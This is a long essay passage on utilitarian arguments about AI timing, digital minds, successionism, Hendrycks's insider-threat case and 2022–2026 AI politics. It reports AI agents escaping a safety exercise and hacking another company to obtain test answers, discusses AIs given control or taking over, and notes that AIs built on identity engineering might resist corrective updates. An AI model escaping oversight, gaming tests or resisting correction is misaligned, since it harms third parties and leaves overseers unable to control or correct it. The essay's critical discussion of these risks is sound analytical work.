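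Safety tests can improve the decision about when to launch. In one version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is, so they run tests that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. They launch sooner if it passes and wait longer if it fails. In the five-year scenario, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk from about 20% to 17%.

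Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early, drive research into secret or military programmes, or become permanent. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances dangerously fast when the pause ends. These are reasonable concerns about how to design a pause, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. Partly because of these risks, he writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

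### What the model leaves out

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adopts a person-affecting view, so it leaves out future generations. It also sets aside digital minds, which Bostrom groups with aliens and simulations as "arcane" matters for later work. It considers what would be good for the people at risk, but not whether they have agreed to take that risk.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) had already separated the two moral views and noted that the people alive now might have reason to hurry. His 2026 paper develops that side of the argument, which surprised some readers given the earlier paper. Bostrom still cites the 2003 paper for the claim that very long delays can be best from an impersonal standpoint.

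In the same model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years on the person-affecting view. A total utilitarian who expects the future to last a billion years loses a billionth of it with each year of delay, and so would wait about 170 years if there were no other dangers. If other existential risks added 0.01% a year, that wait would fall to around 60 years.

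### Do people want only longer lives?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the forum discussion that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours waiting, but said that concern for elderly parents favours hurrying. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk. But people alive today have this wish, so a person-affecting theory that respects their preferences should count it even if it gives no weight to future people.

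Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, went further and called indifference to humanity's future "deeply sociopathic". He argued that almost any politician would be horrified by a case like Glover's infertility pill, even if everyone lived happily until they died, and that earlier generations using Bostrom's reasoning would have gambled everything on a small chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that voters and governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live. Another participant pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people, when asked directly, did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad.

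Bostrom is probably right about governments, but people who care far more about their own lives than about humanity's future could still prefer a longer wait than his results suggest. One reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a purely self-interested person does best to wait eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Someone willing to settle for 1,008 years would wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%.

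### The 97% figure and consent

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk can also be read as the fraction of people who die when superintelligence is launched. A forum reader used this to restate the simplest model as an offer to kill 97% of humanity so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. In the model, this is equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies, yet most people would find the offer monstrous. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to Bostrom's gamble, because some people would certainly survive to have descendants.

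Bostrom answered that the simplest model shows only when average life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that his later models include other considerations. He also thought that killing people chosen by lottery might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. His first answer is reasonable, but the paper makes the misreading easy, because the table that gives the 97% figure is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". The distinction between killing and allowing is less convincing, since a company that launches a system it knows might kill everyone is doing more than allowing progress. The reader added that the problem extends beyond the 97% case. Under the timing model, a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year leads to a launch while the risk is still 32%.

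In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, who had argued with Bostrom over hedonium years earlier, objects mainly to the lack of consent. He accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Surgeons need a patient's permission even when an operation would clearly help. Launching superintelligence would also endanger people who had refused it and children too young to choose.

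Bostrom had told Kulveit that the surgical patient would presumably make the final decision, and that working out the tradeoffs could inform the choice whoever makes it. He also expected the processes deciding the outcome not to be fully legitimate. His reply is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's demand. A high life expectancy could be a good reason for a person to vote for a launch, but it wouldn't entitle a company to launch without a vote.

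Häggström also suspected that the paper's narrow scope would let Bostrom disown the policies that readers took from it. Bostrom told critics in the forum that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but saw it as one part of a more plausible mixture. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the slogan and forget the assumptions, Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. The abstract and the conclusion state the person-affecting view, and Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reprinted that part of the abstract along with the slogan. Häggström still feared that policymakers and AI executives would treat the paper as a reason to race.

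Several readers pointed out that superintelligence isn't the only way to lower the death rate. Narrower AI systems might help researchers slow ageing without the same danger, and fewer people would then die during a delay. Bostrom models such a fall in death rates and finds that it lengthens the best pause, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. He agreed in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a slower schedule better for people now alive. Funding that research would therefore help both people who want to live longer and people who want more time for safety, whatever their moral views.

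## 2021 to 2026: arguments about replacing humans with AI

Bostrom set digital minds aside in his 2026 paper on timing. This is a large omission for utilitarians, who have long held that species makes no moral difference in itself. In their view, an animal's pain counts as much as an equally bad human pain, and if some AI systems could feel pain and pleasure, theirs would count too. If those systems were also far more numerous than people, or much happier for the same amount of energy, a total utilitarian would seem to have reason to give them the resources that people live on. Critics say that total utilitarianism therefore leads directly to successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humans.

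### From utility monsters to super-beneficiaries

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the problem in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. He imagined "utility monsters" who gain far more from any sacrifice other people make than those people lose, so the theory seems to require everyone to give up everything for them. Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, but he pointed out that a large enough population would have the same effect.

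In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, published as a book chapter in 2021, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that AI could make utility monsters real. They consider "monster" pejorative and instead write of "super-beneficiaries", beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. They list nine ways in which digital minds might qualify. Software is easy to copy and cheap to run. In one example, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than humans, so they could have thousands of years of experience in a single calendar year.

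They also argue that engineers might build minds whose pleasures are as intense as our worst pains. A few moments in a fire can end a person's chances of having more children, while no single meal or sexual act does nearly as much for reproduction. Natural selection therefore favoured agonising injuries more strongly than ecstatic pleasures, a limit that need not apply to engineered minds. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, it would be even easier to create minds with high wellbeing, since a mind could want nothing more than for at least fourteen stars to exist.

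Shulman and Bostrom think there are so many routes that at least one will probably work. A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that they don't distinguish individuals who benefit more than any human could from populations that merely outnumber humans. The difference matters to anyone who agrees with Scanlon that many small claims can't together outweigh a large one. A billion digital minds with ordinary lives would each have about the same claim as a person, whereas a mind that could gain a thousand times as much would have a much stronger one.

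Digital minds may well become numerous before any of them has a far greater capacity for wellbeing than a human. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people who work on digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related subjects. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that somebody creates one by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Asked to assume that the first digital mind is an AI system built by 2040, the median respondent expected digital minds to match the total capacity for wellbeing of a billion humans within five years. But most doubted that minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity would contribute much in the first decade. Respondents disagreed about whether digital minds' lives would be good on balance, though they leaned slightly towards yes. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample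 probably contains too many people who already consider the subject important.

### 99.99% and 0.01%

Shulman and Bostrom write that, if super-beneficiaries already exist and everyone would comply, "a simple utilitarian perspective" implies that people ought to hand over all resources to them and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. They are describing what a simple theory implies, not recommending it. They compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, the split is about 99.99% as good as the best option. They think it might also be more than 90% as good as the best option from an ordinary human perspective, because digital minds would create enormous wealth.

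That second figure depends on settling space. Bostrom estimates that $2 \times 10^{20}$ stars are reachable, and 0.01% of them comes to about 2.5 million stars for each person now alive. If the two sides were dividing only the Earth's land, all 8 billion humans would share about 15,000 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Connecticut. Humans who accepted the deal early would therefore be relying on a promise about wealth that didn't exist yet. Shulman and Bostrom regard keeping the promise as the harder problem. They suggest, among other things, creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement, and they discuss whether it is wrong to design a mind so that it will consent.

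Häggström's objection to Bostrom's galaxy-sized preserve applies here too, since a ten-thousandth of $10^{52}$ lives is still $10^{48}$ lives. A utilitarian can reply that if a fight over resources could destroy the whole future, leaving humans their share is worth it whenever it lowers the chance of that fight by more than one in 10,000. This gives even a ruthless utilitarian a reason to compromise, but only while humans are strong enough to fight.

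Shulman and Bostrom endorse something like the split as a practical compromise between moral views, but don't claim that it is the best outcome in theory. They think that ignoring digital minds' interests could be a moral catastrophe, and that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. They argue that the problem matters for non-utilitarians too. If a government paid every citizen an equal basic income and digital citizens could copy themselves at will, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. Limits on copying needn't be prejudiced, because human societies would surely also restrict reproduction if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

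### Extinction without existential catastrophe

Since Bostrom defined "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, human extinction and existential catastrophe can come apart:

| | The future is about as good as it could be | Most of its potential is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Humans survive | Humans flourish, perhaps alongside digital minds | Existential catastrophe without extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship |
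| Humans die out | Extinction without existential catastrophe: happy AI successors fill space | Both: machines that feel nothing fill space |

Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes used "x-risk" for threats to all Earth-originating intelligent life and "hx-risk" for threats to humans. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, describes this usage in *Suicidal Compassion*, a September 2026 essay in AI Frontiers that attacks utilitarianism at AI companies. He is right that the broader term can hide a disagreement. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people who value creating good lives would regard a failure to create super-beneficiaries as an existential catastrophe, even if humans lived happily ever after. Two people who both want to "reduce existential risk" could therefore disagree about whether humans need to survive.

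Utilitarians who value digital minds and those who don't would still agree about many of the dangers. Both would consider it a disaster if an AI killed everybody to make paperclips. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a forum discussion of Hendrycks's essay, one commenter argued that successionism is no reason to build superintelligence as things stand, because a misaligned system would pursue arbitrary goals rather than anyone's wellbeing, including its own. Another replied that an AI told to maximise its own wellbeing might do that very well and also wipe out humans. That is possible, but someone would first have to reliably give the AI that goal, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

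### Valuing wellbeing or valuing intelligence

Some successionists aren't utilitarians. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has said that succession to AI is inevitable and that "we should not resist succession". Larry Page, Google's former chief executive, reportedly called digital life the natural and desirable next step and argued with Elon Musk that AI should replace humans. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the accelerationist movement e/acc, wants more intelligence in the universe and thinks attachment to the human form hinders this. Accelerationists believe AI development should go as fast as possible. They need not welcome human extinction, though AI Frontiers treats the two positions as closely linked.

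A utilitarian who cares about experience would see no value in a future where brilliant machines spread through the galaxy but feel nothing, while someone who values intelligence for its own sake might be delighted by it. Their reactions to simple minds in eternal bliss would probably be the reverse. Evidence that AI can't feel would therefore undermine the utilitarian case for AI successors, but not Verdon's.

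The argument from evolution is the weaker of the two. Natural selection favours whatever survives and reproduces, including parasites, so even if AI outcompeted us, that wouldn't show the result was good. If succession were inevitable, there would also be little point in urging people to accept it. Sutton has made a better argument that doesn't rely on evolution. He said that human extinction would be OK *if* humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. That is a claim about value, and he would need to say what makes one universe better than another.

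### An insider threat?

The main argument of Hendrycks's essay goes roughly like this:

1. If AIs could be much happier than humans, total utilitarianism would recommend replacing humans with them, or at least risking human extinction for their sake.
2. Many influential people at AI companies hold total utilitarianism or lean towards it.
3. Some of them might act on it if they had to choose between human survival and a vast amount of wellbeing.
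4. So the public should treat the theory's influence as a severe insider threat.

Shulman and Bostrom's verdict on simple utilitarianism supports the claim that the theory implies replacing humans with AIs, but only if the AIs are conscious, their lives are good, and humans are an obstacle to such lives.

There is much less evidence about what employees believe. Hendrycks cites a guess by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, that about 10% of people working in AI would accept human extinction because they expect AI to be morally better than us, and another 5% because they expect it to be fitter to survive. Critch's figures are impressions, not survey results. The 10% needn't be utilitarians, since a Kantian could believe that a more rational being would be morally superior. According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary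 committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution, and that many of them have said so publicly. His testimony is better evidence that such people exist than of how many there are.

Much of the essay's other evidence concerns ties to effective altruism, including shared houses and marriages, but a person's marriage is weak evidence of their views on population ethics. Holden Karnofsky, whom Hendrycks names, recommends "thin utilitarianism" in *Future-proof ethics*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. This approach aims at the greatest good for the greatest number without taking on every view that utilitarians traditionally hold. The post confirms that utilitarian ideas influence Karnofsky, but it doesn't show that he would accept happier machines replacing humanity.

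Most people in the forum discussion didn't recognise themselves in the essay. One wrote that effective altruists worry about human extinction "almost obsessively", and that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AIs may feel nothing or may suffer. The same commenter objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes where it leads, as slave owners might have done. The person who started the discussion thought the essay was well informed and said that effective altruists need an answer to it. *The Happiness Maximizer*, an entry in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, had already called the movement an existential risk, so the worry doesn't come only from outsiders.

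### From belief to conduct

Hendrycks imagines that the public votes to keep humans in charge of everything, and that some utilitarian employees see this as "lock-in", a permanent loss of the wellbeing AIs might have had. They might then release AIs that share their values and could take control, accepting some risk of extinction, though Hendrycks doesn't claim that they want humans to die out.

Hendrycks's best evidence that anyone thinks this way comes from Matthew Adelstein, the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. Adelstein has worked at Forethought, but publishing an argument for a handover is very different from secretly releasing a dangerous system. Hendrycks also quotes Forethought's Tom Davidson as writing that a human takeover might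 be worse than an AI takeover, but acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy.

Most utilitarians would follow the law in this situation, because their own theory gives them reasons to trust tested rules. But one person who didn't might be enough to release a dangerous system. Suppose 5,000 people had the access to do so, a tenth of them favoured AI successors, and each of those had a one-in-a-thousand chance of acting on that view. With these made-up numbers, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 39%.

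Companies could stop a utilitarian employee from copying or releasing a model without asking about anyone's philosophy. A rule that no one person can do either would also stop spies, thieves and accelerationists. Screening staff for utilitarianism would probably work badly, since people can hide their beliefs, as Hendrycks suspects accelerationists at AI companies already do. He suggests that once AI can do most AI research, the US government might block utilitarian influence inside the companies. Officials would then have to decide which moral theories disqualify a person from working on AI, and that power seems dangerous. His objection that a few people shouldn't gamble with everyone's future is stronger, but it applies equally to executives who take that gamble for money.

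*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published by AI Frontiers in November, makes the related charge that effective altruists are now too closely tied to AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and argues that humanists should lead instead. Ties to AI companies and willingness to be succeeded by AI are separate problems. Someone with a stake in an AI company might be reluctant to oppose it even if they care only about humans. Disclosing the stake would help others judge that person's advice, but disclosure would not address the views of someone with no stake who sincerely prefers AI successors.

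MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, argued in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that the movement should work on AI welfare and on the danger of a few humans gaining too much power. A person could support both without being open to handing control to AIs.

### Should a total utilitarian hand over the future?

The usual reply to successionism is that nobody knows whether AI can be conscious. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models can't feel or suffer. In his view, values and feelings come from the vulnerability of living things, which must constantly maintain themselves or die. A language model produces text for people and has nothing of its own to protect. If he is right, replacing humanity with such systems would destroy everything a utilitarian cares about. His argument depends on a contested theory, though, and many philosophers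 think the right kind of information processing would be enough to produce feeling.

Someone who maximises expected value could favour replacing humans with AI even if they were uncertain whether the AI would be conscious. If there were only a 1% chance that it would be, but it would then have 1,000 times as much wellbeing as humans, replacement would have ten times the expected value of keeping humans. This is a new form of the problem of fanaticism, and anyone who distrusts small chances of enormous payoffs has the same reason to distrust this argument.

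A much better reply is that we should wait. By the reasoning of Bostrom's 2003 paper, a total utilitarian who expects the future to last a billion years should spend 1,000 years studying consciousness first if that lowers the chance of filling the universe with machines that feel nothing by more than about one in a million. Humanity can still create digital minds later, but nobody could correct the mistake after humans went extinct. Barnett's argument that an AI civilisation might be as valuable as ours gives no reason to hurry.

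The weak point is whether humans would ever use the option. A utilitarian would prefer to hand over control now if they thought doing so had a 50% chance of producing a wonderful future and leaving humans in charge had only a 30% chance. Adelstein's argument takes this form. But both probabilities are guesses, and the people making them can't test whether a "philosophically reflective" AI reasons well about ethics or merely sounds as if it does.

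Moral uncertainty also doesn't reliably protect humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some ways of handling it would have a person give all resources to super-beneficiaries even if they think total utilitarianism is probably false, because the stakes are so much higher if it is true. They find it more plausible to set aside at least some resources for existing humans. Rights protect humans more firmly, since anyone who accepts a near-absolute constraint against killing, as Greaves and MacAskill do, can't support exterminating 8 billion people for the sake of happier successors. That constraint applies less clearly to a slow decline in which AIs outbid humans for land and energy but nobody kills anyone, so people who want to prevent such a decline would also need to defend human property and political power.

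### Hendrycks's alternative

Hendrycks wants AIs to follow common-sense morality, and he offers a formal theory that he thinks captures it. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that an agent $u$ should maximise

$$S_u = \sum_i c_u(i) \times w(i)$$

where $w(i)$ is the wellbeing of individual $i$ and $c_u(i)$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much of the agent's identity that individual carries. In a simplified version, a person's identity is a collection of pieces of information, such as memories and values, and everyone who holds a piece shares the credit for it equally. A memory that only two people share counts half for each, while knowledge of a common language counts for almost nothing. If $c$ is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else, the formula gives egoism, and if it is the same for everybody, it gives utilitarianism.

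The theory explains why parents may save their own child before two strangers, and why a mayor shouldn't sell Chicago's parks to power an ecstatic computer. Hendrycks also estimated the weights for a typical person:

| Whose wellbeing | Weight |
|---|---|
| The person's own | 0.577 |
| Spouse | 0.093 |
| Only child | 0.085 |
| Close AI companion, if conscious | 0.070 |
| Best friend | 0.020 |
| All 7.8 billion foreign strangers combined | 0.0049 |
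| Family dog | 0.0038 |

The theory is meant to protect humanity from AI, but with these numbers it gives one AI companion 14 times as much weight as everyone in other countries combined, and it gives the dog nearly four-fifths as much weight as all those people. Shulman and Bostrom had already warned that a rule favouring members of one's own community wouldn't exclude AIs, because people may have closer ties to an AI assistant than to humans on the other side of the world.

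In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, Bentham's Bulldog objects that, with weights like these, enjoying one meal would matter more than feeding everyone in India. Hendrycks calls the estimates illustrative and adds that people have further reasons not to harm strangers, since everyone gains from a society that punishes cruelty. This argument holds for people who need one another's cooperation, but a superintelligence might not need human cooperation.

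The formula stops huge numbers of barely happy AIs from outweighing humanity, because adding more AIs with the same generic knowledge only divides the credit for that knowledge further. It is less effective against utility monsters. Suppose 10 billion people each have wellbeing of 10, and AIs would share a tenth of the human community's pattern, mostly language and general knowledge.

| Population | Total wellbeing | Score on Hendrycks's formula |
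|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 100 billion | 10 |
| Humans plus 100 trillion AIs with wellbeing 1 | 100.1 trillion | 9.1 |
| Only 100 trillion AIs with wellbeing 1 | 100 trillion | 0.1 |
| Only 100 trillion AIs with wellbeing 1,000 | 100,000 trillion | 100 |

With these numbers, the theory implies that humans should be replaced by any AIs that are more than ten times as happy. If the AIs shared only a hundredth of the pattern, they would have to be more than 100 times as happy, which super-beneficiaries might be. A limit on how much one being's wellbeing can count would prevent the theory from implying replacement in such cases.

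Bentham's Bulldog found a stranger result. If everyone alive is in agony, creating a vast number of people in less severe agony improves the score, because some of the weight shifts from the existing people's wellbeing to the newcomers'. With wellbeing of −100 for existing people and −50 for the newcomers, the score rises from −100 to about −95. Someone who rejects utilitarianism because its conclusions are appalling can hardly accept this one. They can instead defend human survival by appealing to rights or to loyalty to other people, without a formula for how much of a person is carried on in others.

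Hendrycks also has a practical proposal, which he calls identity engineering. He wants each AI to build up years of private history with particular people, so that protecting them becomes part of protecting itself. An attack on humanity would then threaten many AIs, and they would defend their companions. But people with no AI companion, who would probably be among the world's poorest, would have few defenders. An AI that cared about its own identity might also be harder to correct. Hendrycks expects it to resist updates that erase its memories or change its core character, but developers might need to make those changes if it became dangerous.

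## 2022 to 2026: technology companies, governments and the public

By the time Hendrycks wrote about a hypothetical utilitarian insider, the public had already learned of a very large crime by a prominent utilitarian, Sam Bankman-Fried. In November 2022 FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he founded, went bankrupt with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. Bankman-Fried had promised to give away most of his fortune, and 80,000 Hours had called him the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. Six days after the bankruptcy, 80,000 Hours added a note to its interview with him withdrawing its endorsement.

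### FTX and double or nothing

Ten months earlier, in the podcast episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), the economist Tyler Cowen had asked Bankman-Fried whether he would take a gamble with a 51% chance of gaining a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried said he would, as long as the two Earths never interacted, since otherwise people from the first might have settled the second anyway. He was also willing to keep playing, double or nothing.

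| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 1 in 420 trillion | 1.1 quadrillion | 2.69 |

Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%, so someone who maximises that number will agree to 50 rounds, even though they are practically certain to end up with nothing. In Beckstead and Thomas's terms, this choice is reckless.

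When Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried in March 2024, he described him as "willing to flip a coin" over the survival of life on Earth. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, posted the remark beside the old exchange in which Bankman-Fried had answered that thought experiment. The 25-year sentence was for defrauding FTX's customers (Confino, 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*), not for a strange answer to a thought experiment.

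Utilitarianism may still have influenced the size of Sam Bankman-Fried's bets. A second yacht adds less to its owner's life than the first, but a second million dollars spent on malaria nets saves about as many people as the first million, so a donor has less reason than a yacht buyer to avoid risk. Bankman-Fried said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people trying to help the world would therefore be over-represented among the most successful people, and maybe also among the least successful.

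That is sound advice for a small donor. Suppose other people give a cause $1 billion, and each doubling of the total does the same amount of good. A donor with $20 million should bet it all at double or nothing if the chance of winning is above 50.5%. A donor with $10 billion would need a chance of about 79%, because losing would cut the cause's funds from $11 billion to $1 billion. Bankman-Fried was much closer to the second donor, so he should have been cautious by a careful expected-value calculation.

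He was also betting with other people's money. It is hard to see how the fraud could have looked good in expectation, given the customers' losses, the chance of getting caught and the damage to every cause he supported. Effective altruists could fairly say that he had calculated badly and broken the rules that most utilitarians recommend. However, Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, testified that he didn't think utilitarianism could justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal". If so, he had rejected the part of the theory that would have stopped him. After the collapse, he also suggested to a journalist that some of his talk about ethics had been for show, so his sincerity is uncertain.

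Bankman-Fried's companies had invested $500 million in Anthropic, and the bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. The profit helped to repay creditors, but it doesn't excuse him, because the customers had never agreed to take the risk. Häggström makes much the same complaint about launching superintelligence without asking anyone.

### 2023: a sentence about extinction

In May 2023 Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

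The sentence contains no probability, no policy and no mention of future generations. It lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which governments already try to prevent for the sake of people now alive, and a strong longtermist would find it rather weak to call the risk only "a" priority. These omissions let the organisers get signatures from people who agreed on little else. The three company heads went on building more powerful systems. That is consistent with signing if they believed that someone less careful would otherwise build them first, but critics could reasonably wonder what signing had committed the company heads to.

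### The accelerationists

The online movement e/acc, short for "effective accelerationism", started in 2022 with a name that parodied effective altruism. Its founders wrote under pseudonyms until *Forbes* identified one of them as the physicist Guillaume Verdon in December 2023. They argued that the universe favours structures that use more and more energy and that civilisation should follow this tendency.

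In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Marc Andreessen counted existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas behind what he saw as a long campaign to demoralise society. He wrote that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them was "a form of murder". He also wanted the Earth's population to grow to 50 billion or more and then spread to other planets.

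Andreessen's manifesto lists existential risk among the bad ideas, but its reasoning is surprisingly close to Bostrom's. It shares the argument in *Astronomical Waste* that delay loses lives and a bigger population is better, but omits the argument that the risk of losing everything matters more. About 62 million people die each year. If having AI a year sooner would save a tenth of them, or 6.2 million people, an added extinction risk of about one in 1,300 would cancel the gain, counting only people now alive. Andreessen would say that the real risk is far smaller. In an essay that June, he had called the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity a category error, because AI isn't alive and doesn't want anything. But Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip maker would be dangerous without being alive or having human desires.

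### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned to the job in less than a week.

Two of the four directors who removed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of an effective altruist charity. Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, and many people in the industry agreed.

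The evidence since then mostly suggests that the board had other reasons for dismissing Altman. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days between Altman's dismissal and return, said that the board hadn't acted over a specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, and that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four directors who removed Altman, later testified that he had written a long memo accusing him of a pattern of lying. Sutskever wasn't known as an effective altruist, and a board at any kind of company could dismiss a chief executive for such conduct.

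Safety still mattered indirectly, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't supervise a dangerous technology. It also affected how the directors behaved when the company seemed about to collapse. *The New York Times* reported that Toner told executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. To investors this sounded like fanaticism. But OpenAI had said in its charter that its main duty was to humanity, and had promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI. A director could take those commitments literally without knowing about total utilitarianism. Employees and investors had more power than the charter, which is probably the more useful lesson for anyone hoping that a company's founding documents will restrain it.

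### California's SB 1047

The next dispute was over SB 1047, a bill that the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued over "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

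At $10 million per statistical life, $500 million is worth 50 lives. A legislator could think the state should try to prevent a loss of that size without believing in a risk of human extinction, let alone in $10^{16}$ future people. Opponents nevertheless pointed out that the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had co-sponsored the bill and that Open Philanthropy had funded the centre. Neither fact helped a legislator judge whether an audit was worth its cost.

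OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size, when a smaller model used for something risky might be just as dangerous. That is a good reason to add rules for risky uses, but less clearly a reason to leave the largest models alone, since new dangerous abilities tend to appear in them first. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

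### September 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because, he said, the company was "gambling with our lives". He probably gave up millions of dollars in shares, according to Alexander. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* credits his posts with setting off that month's alarm about AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how over a thousand OpenAI agents had already escaped a safety exercise and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to their assignment. Altman, Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all called for slower development.

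Amodei's remarks drove down chip companies' shares on Monday 14 September, and President Trump responded the same day. He told Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia that robots would not be taking over, then said, "The whole thing is a hoax." Futrelle (2026) recounts in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* that Trump also wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI pleased only China.

The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" with a picture of Trump raising his fist. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had been using the phrase "defective altruism" since earlier in the year, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI without restrictions. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, described organisations linked to effective altruism as a "Doomer Industrial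 Complex". He said that companies like Anthropic stress safety so that the resulting rules will hurt their competitors, and that the final aim is "Global AI Governance".

A memo that circulated in the White House accuses effective altruists of putting "future hypothetical people over the living", and of preferring shrimp to families and possible machine minds to Americans. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, report that its author was a political adviser to Trump who worked outside the White House.

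The line about hypothetical people is a fairly accurate description of strong longtermism, since Greaves and MacAskill think that effects on the far future should determine the most important choices. It poorly describes why Coxon quit, because "our lives" presumably means the lives of people who exist. The memo's complaint is strongest against someone who would accept large sacrifices now to remove a one-in-a-million risk, and barely applies to someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 10%.

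Scribner reports that the administration also claimed the safety movement's approach would leave the United States behind China. This argument didn't depend on anyone's philosophy, and it is a serious one, because an American slowdown might achieve little for anyone if it only changed which country built a dangerous system first. But the argument supports an agreement with China at least as well as a race, and Trump had rejected an international slowdown.

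The campaign doesn't seem to have reassured the public. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cite a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. They think anti-AI feeling grew after the attacks began. One poll can't establish that, and "moderate" could mean almost anything from 1% to 50%. But fear this widespread is hard to blame on effective altruism, which Futrelle says most Americans have never heard of.

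### Who is tied to whom

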